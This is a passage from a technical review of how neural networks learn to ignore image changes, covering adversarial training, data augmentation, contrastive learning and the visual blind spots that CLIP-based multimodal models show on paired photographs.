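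The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image each class can contain, whereas a learner has only a sample. A new photograph of a dog is far from all the cat images in the training set, but it may be even farther from the dog images. The proof therefore does not establish how much data a learner needs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and ordinary learning reaches 100% test accuracy, yet learning a robust classifier takes more data.

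Yang and colleagues' own experiments also suggest a shortage of data rather than capacity. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 93% accurate on attacked training images but only 44% accurate on attacked test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the training set robustly, but much of that robustness did not carry over to the test images.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, sometimes helped. On the house numbers, it raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 54% to 62% and its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 94%. The best ordinary network had an ordinary accuracy of 97%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of the two TRADES networks by 2 and 4 points, but it didn't help plain adversarial training.

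Optimisation is another obstacle, especially when the attack used in training takes little compute. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2025 experiment, trained with a single-step attack at 8/255, reached 84.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, still occurs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), half the runs of a fast method collapsed without a safeguard. With it, all four runs succeeded, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A slower, multi-step method still did better.

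A more basic problem is that Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset, not between all the images that people would recognise. For MNIST, half the smallest distance between training digits is 0.37, so some classifier has perfect robust accuracy on those digits at a radius of 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues altered test digits within that radius and changed the true label of about a fifth of them, so the theorem does not show that such a classifier would agree with people on every image within that radius.

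### Attacked photographs that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in photographs at the usual radius of 8/255. They first asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. With synthetic images as good as real ones, one of the formulas is

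$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The last two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains.

The formulas suggested that the previous record model was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a point above the record. The 73.7% model was trained with more compute.

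The fitted value of $E$ implies that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, however large the network and dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the networks they trained, so the plateau is more credible as a warning about the computation required than as an exact limit.

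Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the raters agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a picture of that class. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

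The three raters were a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack does not explain every human error. However, nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified "correctly", so the number of invalid images could be higher. If any of these had visibly changed class while the network kept the original label, the benchmark would count an invariance-based error as a success.

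Bartoldson and colleagues call perfect robustness impossible, while Yang and colleagues prove that it is possible for separated data. They can both be right if they mean different things by "perfect robustness". A classifier can get a perfect benchmark score by giving the original label to every image in the ball, including any that now plainly show another animal, but it would then disagree with people about those images. Scores above some point, which may be near 90% on CIFAR-10, would therefore indicate excess invariance.

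There has been little visible progress on these scores since 2024. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, though the ranking may be missing newer work. Recent defences still tend to lose some accuracy on unperturbed images, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls a common trade-off. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the benchmark, but the fast-training experiments of November 2026 still used the full CIFAR-10 test set, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

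### What robust representations keep

Adversarial training also changes what a network's representation preserves. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs, a source and a target, and adjusted the source's pixels until its representation, taken from the last layer before the class scores, matched the target's. The result usually still looked like the source when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but looked similar to the target when they used an adversarially trained one. The method also worked with the adversarially trained network when they started from random noise or used targets from classes the network had never seen.

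Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the source image could move in L2 distance. A small change brought the ordinary network's representation of the source close to that of the target, but the robust network required a change much larger than the perturbations in its training. They describe robust representations as approximately invertible, because one can recover the main content of an image from them.

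A small example shows how a network trained to ignore more can keep more. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a shape $h$ and a faint pattern $n$. A dog has $h = 1$ and $n = 0.02$, and a cat has $h = -1$ and $n = -0.02$. Each network reduces the image to a single number and labels the image "dog" if that number is positive.

| Network | Representation | Dog | Cat | Cat with $n$ raised by 0.06 |
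|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $h + 100n$ | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Robust | $h$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the ordinary network, a tiny change to the cat image moves its representation to the dog's. The network is therefore too sensitive to $n$, and also too invariant, because it gives a cat-shaped image and a dog the same representation. The robust network has neither fault. Its label for the dog stays the same under any change with an L2 size below 1, compared with about 0.03 for the ordinary network, yet it never gives a cat shape and a dog shape the same representation.

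Both networks turn two numbers into one, so both must give some different images the same representation. Adversarial training changes which images share a representation. The robust network merges images that differ only in the faint pattern, which people would not notice, and separates images that differ in shape. In this sense, a network's internal representation can be less invariant even though more changes to the image leave its decisions the same.

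Engstrom and colleagues judged their images only by eye, and the studies of metamers and class regions suggest that real robust networks only partly achieve this.

### Transfer and fine-grained tasks

If robust representations keep more of what people see, they should be useful for tasks the network wasn't trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 image collections. They trained a linear classifier on an ImageNet network's fixed representation and, in a separate setting, retrained the whole network. For each collection, they chose the best architecture and the best L2 training radius. The table shows accuracy on seven of the twelve.

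| Task | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Flower species | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

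The robust networks did at least as well with fixed representations on all 12 tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Still, among six architectures trained at the same radius of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, and this correlation was stronger than among ordinary networks. Robustness seems to improve the representation more than the lost accuracy harms it.

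The last five rows are fine-grained tasks, in which the classes differ in small details. The robust networks' advantage there was much smaller than on the two CIFAR datasets, and it almost vanished after retraining. The best training radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100 but about ten times smaller for the other tasks, so the "robust" networks that did best on aircraft or birds were only slightly robust.

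Salman and colleagues explain this with a task in which a single pixel determines the class. If that pixel differs between the classes by less than the training radius, a robust network has learned to ignore the difference that determines the class. The equivalent in the cat and dog example would be a task whose label depends on $n$.

Salman and colleagues tested the explanation by shrinking the images in all 12 collections to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy then varied with training radius in almost the same way for every collection as it did for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This fits the view that a larger radius harms fine-grained tasks by removing detail they need, because the harm largely disappeared once the images no longer contained that detail. Salman and colleagues consider the result supporting evidence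 rather than proof, since resolution is only a crude stand-in for how fine the differences between classes are.

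## Training a network to ignore colour or cropping, and the distinctions it then misses

Salman and colleagues traced the weaker results of robust networks on birds and aircraft to fine details that those networks had learned to ignore. Networks can also learn to ignore such details without adversarial training. Most image networks learn from photographs that have been randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured, which is called data augmentation. They learn to treat the altered versions alike, so whoever picks the alterations also decides what the network will ignore, often before knowing what tasks it will be used for.

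### Pulling altered copies together

Contrastive learning trains a network on images without labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make two copies of an image and alter each at random, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours.
2. Run both copies through the network, and pass each representation through a few extra layers that produce a vector of length 1. Call the two vectors $q$ and $k^+$.
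3. Do the same with many other images to get vectors $k^-$.
4. Adjust the network so that $q$ has a larger inner product with $k^+$ than with any $k^-$.

The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in inner product. With $\tau = 0.2$ and two other images, each with an inner product of 0.1 with $q$, the loss is 0.04 if $q \cdot k^+$ is 0.9 and 0.24 if it is 0.5. After training, researchers usually drop the extra layers and train a linear classifier on the representation.

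Now suppose the images show 32 species of flower, with eight shapes that each come in four equally common colours. If every copy gets a random colour, a representation that records colour gives the two copies of a flower different vectors, which raises the loss. Colour doesn't help distinguish the flower from other images either, because their colours are random too. Training therefore removes colour from the vectors that the loss compares. A classifier given only those vectors can still recognise the shape every time, but it has to guess among the four species with that shape, so it is right 25% of the time.

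Changing the colours is still useful because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could otherwise match them by colour and learn little about shape. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried a variant that left one copy unaltered and changed only the colours of the other. This made the matching too easy, and accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 74.9%.

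### How much the two copies should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe the choice of alterations in terms of mutual information. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two copies, $x$ the original image and $y$ the label in some later task. An ideal contrastive network keeps exactly the information that the copies share, $I(v_1; v_2)$. If the shared information is less than $I(x; y)$, the representation lacks something the task needs. If it is more, the representation contains nuisances, which can make the later classifier generalise worse. At the "sweet spot" between the two, the copies share everything the task needs and nothing else.

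In the flower example, shape holds three bits and colour holds two. Naming the shape requires only the first three bits, while naming the species requires all five, so no set of alterations can make the copies share exactly the right amount of information for both tasks. Copies with random colours share only the three bits of shape, which is two too few for naming the species. If the colours are unchanged, the copies share all five bits, including two that the shape task doesn't need.

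Tian and colleagues cut two patches from one photograph and varied the distance between them to find how much information the patches should share. Nearby patches share more. As the distance grew, accuracy on two object datasets rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) reports the same rise and fall for other alterations. By combining stronger alterations, Tian and colleagues reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. That combination is tuned to naming objects, and the flower example suggests it could be a poor choice for another task.

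They tested the dependence on the task with videos of a digit moving over a background photograph. The first view was a series of frames, and the second was a single frame that shared only chosen properties with the video. They then trained a separate linear layer for each of three tasks. Guessing would give a 90% error for both the digit and the background, which have ten classes each.

| Shared by the two views | Digit error | Background error | Error in the digit's position |
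|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| Ordinary training with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.9 pixels |

The first three rows follow the theory, as each representation is best at the task whose information the views share. The fourth row is an exception, because the views share the digit, the background and the position, yet the network learned almost nothing about the digit. The background alone was enough to match the views, so training did not push the network to use the rest. *Gradient Starvation* describes a similar effect in training with labels. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that the contrastive loss has many local minima that discard significant information about the input. A network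 may therefore ignore much more than the alterations it is trained to ignore.

### Asking for the discarded information back

Xiao and colleagues measured how much information a single alteration removes from the representation. They trained a network with MoCo, another standard contrastive method, with and without random quarter turns among the alterations. They then used one linear classifier to identify from the representation which of four angles an image had been turned by, and another to name the object in upright images.

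| Training | Angle (4 options) | Object (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random turns | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Separate spaces, with random turns | 65.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary training with labels | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Adding rotations lowered accuracy by 18 points on the task that needs the angle, and slightly lowered accuracy on objects. Rotating both copies by the same angle hardly helped (45.5%), even though the network no longer had to ignore rotation.

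The 43.3% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the representation kept some information that the loss penalised. One likely reason is that the loss acts on the vectors after the extra layers, while the classifier uses the representation from before those layers. The extra layers can remove information about the angle even if the earlier layers keep it.

The third row shows the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, which gives each alteration its own set of extra layers and its own output space. With turns and colour changes as the alterations, the method makes three further copies of each image besides the one that gives $q$:

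- In the general space, $q$ must match a copy with a different angle and different colours.
- In the rotation space, $q$ must match a copy with the same angle and different colours, and copies of the same image at other angles count as other images.
- In the colour space, $q$ must match a copy with the same colours and a different angle, and recoloured copies count as other images.

The layers that all three spaces share must keep both the angle and the colour, because the network would fail in the rotation space without the angle and in the colour space without the colour.

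Xiao and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 36.2% to 46.1% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 1,010 species. Most of this gain did not come from separating the spaces. The next table compares methods that all used the same colour, rotation and texture alterations. The flower classifier learned from ten examples per species.

| Method | 100 ImageNet classes | 1,010 species | 102 kinds of flower |
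|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.9% | 39.5% | 81.1% |
| MoCo with several sets of extra layers | 80.8% | 43.4% | 80.5% |
| Separate spaces, all joined together | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% |

By this comparison, the separation itself added 2.5 points for wildlife and 1.4 for flowers. The rest of the gain came from additional alterations and a larger representation.

A test within the last network isolates the effect of colour better. A classifier that used only the space trained to ignore all three alterations was 38.5% accurate on wildlife species and 77.6% on flowers. Adding the colour space raised accuracy to 42.9% and 79.5%. The larger representation may also explain part of this increase, since adding the rotation space raised flower accuracy slightly more, to 80.0%.

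### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy for some classes

Augmentation can also remove needed information in ordinary training with labels, even when average accuracy improves. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops enlarged to full size. They varied the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%, a common setting. Average accuracy rose as this minimum fell, but some classes lost more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 68% to 46% for barn spiders and from 62% to 40% for academic gowns.

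The harm carried over to other data. When Balestriero and colleagues froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on 10,000 iNaturalist classes, accuracy on one class fell from 70% without cropping to 30% with it. The network with the best average accuracy on ImageNet was one of the worst for that class.

They attribute the harm to crops that no longer show what the label names. For some classes, 8% of the image is enough to recognise the object, while for others recognition starts to suffer at about 50%. The label stays the same in both cases, so a network that fits the labels perfectly must be wrong about some of the crops. Adversarial training similarly keeps the label fixed throughout the ε-ball.

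This cannot be the full explanation, because weight decay, which only keeps a network's parameters small, also lowered accuracy for some classes. The harm from cropping also depends on the architecture. Balestriero and colleagues tested, at the 99% level, the hypothesis that cropping had helped each class. They rejected it for 26 of the 1,000 classes in the ResNet-50, 7 in a vision transformer and none in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. If cropping had made no difference to any class, chance alone would produce about ten rejections.

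Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed, but those classes still lost accuracy. They suggested that cropping the other classes was enough to bias the whole network.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found a more specific cause. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and the network learns to label it "car". It then gives the same label to photographs from the class "wheel", so its accuracy on that class falls. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from the car photographs.

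They also found that the damage was smaller than it had seemed. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although several may be correct. When they accepted every correct label, the average drop in accuracy for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and no class lost more than 11. In their runs, accuracy on barn spiders, the most striking example in the earlier work, fell from 63% to 47% by the original label, but many of the supposed errors were acceptable answers. With those counted as correct, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

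Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four groups:

| Relation between the two classes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

The network shows a loss of discriminability when it mistakes a frying pan for a wok, or a mortarboard on its own for an academic gown. Its confusions between nearly synonymous classes are not real errors.

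Their remedy is to crop less in classes, such as "car", to which the network wrongly assigns photographs from other classes. They chose the 50 classes where cropping had most increased the number of these errors. For each, they used the crop size that gave the fewest errors in total, counting both photographs wrongly assigned to the class and photographs of the class wrongly assigned to others.

| Training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
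|---|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Crops down to 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder cropping for 50 confusing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last method recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that milder cropping for all classes would have restored, with almost no loss in average accuracy. The method in the third row, a version of the remedy Balestriero and colleagues had tried, made matters much worse. In a small vision transformer, changing the crops for only ten classes raised the accuracy of the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

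Augmentations other than cropping can also harm some classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines this harm for methods that blend two training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that treating training as a two-player game reduces how much augmentation widens the gap between the best and worst classes.

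### Predicting the alteration instead of ignoring it

A network that has to name the angle by which someone turned an image cannot discard the angle. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, add this task to the contrastive loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{contrastive loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{error in predicting the turn}$$

The network still learns to ignore crops and colour changes, but a second set of extra layers is trained to predict from its representation whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This training only encourages an equivariant representation, whereas architectures with built-in shift or rotation symmetry guarantee one. Dangovski and colleagues compared four ways of treating rotations on CIFAR-10, using both SimCLR and SimSiam, a similar method that doesn't contrast an image with other images.

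| Treatment of quarter turns | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Ignored | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Ignored by half the representation, predicted by the other half | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Predicted | 94.1% | 94.2% |

The gains on ImageNet were smaller, between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points after 100 passes through the data. With 800 passes, predicting the rotation raised SimCLR's accuracy from 71.9% to 72.5%.

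Training a network to predict how far an image has been rotated helps it recognise objects, which is surprising because an object's name does not depend on its angle. A likely explanation is that the network must learn something about horses to tell that a photograph of a horse is upside down. The method works only when the images have a usual orientation. Nobody can tell, for example, how far a photograph of a flower taken from directly above has been rotated.

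Training the network to ignore left-right flips and the removal of colour improved the representation. Training it to ignore upside-down flips, blur or inverted colours made the representation worse, while training it to predict them made it better. Dangovski and colleagues conclude that a representation should either ignore an alteration or record it, since splitting the representation in half did worse than leaving rotations out.

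This conclusion may not hold for every dataset, since Xiao and colleagues' separate spaces did help with classifying species. Nearly every object in CIFAR-10 is upright, so a half that ignores rotation is of little use there. Insects and flowers appear at many angles, and a classifier for them might benefit from both halves. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that networks with a built-in symmetry also learned better from a prediction task like this one, and suggests combining the two approaches to equivariance.

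### Learning how much to ignore

In all these methods, a person chooses the alterations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to networks that reason with concepts, recommends contrastive learning to keep such a network from treating a 3 and a 5 as the same concept. It adds that the method has no formal guarantee and that the alterations must preserve what the concepts mean.

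Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, let the training data determine how far to turn an image. Their method, Augerino, treats the largest allowed angle $\theta$ as one more parameter:

1. Turn each training image by a random angle between $-\theta$ and $\theta$.
2. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the turned image.
3. Subtract a small reward for a larger $\theta$.
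4. Adjust the network's parameters and $\theta$ together to lower the result.

Without the reward, training would not favour a wide range of rotations, because rotating the images never makes the training labels easier to fit. The reward makes $\theta$ grow as long as the rotations don't hurt classification. Once a rotated 6 starts to look like a 9, the classification loss rises steeply and $\theta$ stops growing, so the size of the reward matters little. At test time, the method averages the network's predictions over several random rotations.

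Averaging over a limited range of angles makes the predictions only approximately invariant, so tolerance of small turns does not guarantee tolerance of a half turn. For example, if the average covers turns of up to 90 degrees either way, the averages for an upright image and the same image turned by 90 degrees share only half their angles, so the predictions can differ.

In tests where the correct range was known, the method roughly found it. It learned to ignore all rotations when the dataset's digits had random orientations. When the label depended on whether a cartoon figure was upright or upside down, it learned a range of about 45 degrees either way. When the task was to state the angle of a face, the range shrank to almost nothing.

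The gains on ordinary photographs were modest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with the usual fixed set of alterations and 93.8% with Augerino. That last figure came from averaging over four altered copies of each image during training, and with one copy Augerino scored 92.2%, slightly below the fixed set. On a second set of photographs, learning how much to vary brightness and contrast raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.7%, a gain about twice the variation between runs. The benefit was larger for predicting a property of molecules, where the average error fell from 52.7 to 38.3 units, though alterations chosen by experts gave a lower error of 36.5.

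Augerino learns one range of alterations for the whole dataset, so the need to distinguish a 6 from a 9 also limits how far it rotates an 8, and a range that suits most classes could still harm a few. It also needs labels to detect when an alteration has gone too far, and a contrastive network trained for unknown later tasks doesn't have them.

### Photographs that CLIP can barely tell apart

CLIP also learns contrastively, but its two views are a photograph and its caption, so it only has to keep what the two share. Few captions mention which way a dog is facing, so the training does little to preserve that detail. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images matching a given text in CLIP spread along nearly every dimension of the image space. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for excess invariance among real photographs instead.

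They compared CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and selected pairs of photographs by two conditions:

$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}} > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos_{\text{DINOv2}} < 0.6$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the two photographs' representations. If we scale every representation to length 1, the two representations are less than 0.32 apart in CLIP and more than 0.89 apart in DINOv2. Tong and colleagues call such photographs CLIP-blind pairs. They looked at each pair for a difference that CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

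A multimodal model, which answers questions about images in words, gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both photographs. Guessing scores 25%, and giving both photographs the same answer scores zero. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be at least 91% if scored by pairs. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model, scored more than 50 points below that. Of the other models tested, only Google's Gemini did better than guessing. The open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Its predecessor, LLaVA, scored 6.0% or less, which suggests that LLaVA usually gave both photographs the same answer. These results are from late 2023, and several generations of models have followed, so they don't show what the models of 2026 can see.

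Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP and its successors directly, by having them match two photographs with two short descriptions. They sorted the differences between the photographs into nine types and used 15 pairs for each type. The original CLIP matched 19% of the pairs correctly, and the best of the ten models matched 39%. A model with five times as many parameters as the best one scored only 33%, so size alone did not explain the improvement.

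Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. This may be too strong, because the original CLIP got 2 of the 15 viewpoint pairs right, while three of the later models got 8. The orientation results support their conclusion better, since no model got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right.

### Absent from the representation, or present and unused

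A wrong answer about the dog could arise because CLIP's representation does not contain the dog's direction, or because the language model has not learned to extract it from the representation. A better image network would help in the first case, and better training of the language model in the second.

High cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose a dog facing left is represented as (10, 1) and a dog facing right as (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the pair would pass the first condition, yet the sign of the second number always shows which way the dog faces. LLaVA also receives at least 256 vectors per photograph from CLIP, and these could differ even if the single summary vectors nearly match.

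Tong and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the image network. Part of their evidence is that LLaVA-1.5 and another model built on CLIP did worst on the types of difference that CLIP itself often got wrong, with a correlation above 0.7 across the nine types. CLIP discarding the detail would produce this correlation, but so would captions that rarely mention the detail, because both the image network and the language model would then have few training examples of it. The matching test has a similar weakness. CLIP has to represent the description as well as the photograph, so it may fail to tell "left" from "right" in the text rather than in the image.

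For their second argument, they gave LLaVA a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 representations, retrained it, and measured its score on the pairs and on a test of how well it follows instructions.

| Share of DINOv2 | Pairs correct | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Adding the two representations together helped with visual details but made the model worse at following instructions. Alternating vectors from the two networks avoided most of this trade-off. The model then got 16.7% of the pairs right and scored 82.8 on following instructions.

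The selection of the pairs favours this remedy, since DINOv2 had to represent the two photographs in every pair differently. Tong and colleagues report similar improvements with two other image networks that were not used in the selection, which partly answers this objection. All the scores in the table are still below the 25% expected from guessing, so an increase may only mean that the model gave different answers for the two photographs more often.

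A comparison between two versions of LLaVA suggests that CLIP's output contains information the older version did not use. Both versions used CLIP at the same image resolution, but LLaVA-1.5 had better training data and a newer language model. It scored 24.7%, while the older version scored 6.0%. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised the score to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150. So changes to the rest of the system made a larger difference than adding a second image network. But 24.7% is about what guessing would give, so this is weak evidence that LLaVA-1.5 could read the details.

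Xiao and colleagues' experiment with rotations tests the representation more directly, using a new classifier and no language model. It showed that a network trained to ignore an alteration can still retain some information about it. The equivalent for CLIP would be to freeze the network, train a small classifier on its representations to tell dogs facing left from dogs facing right, and test it on new photographs. High accuracy would prove that the representation contains which way the dog faces and that the language model fails to use this information. Low accuracy would be less conclusive, because a more flexible classifier might still recover the direction.
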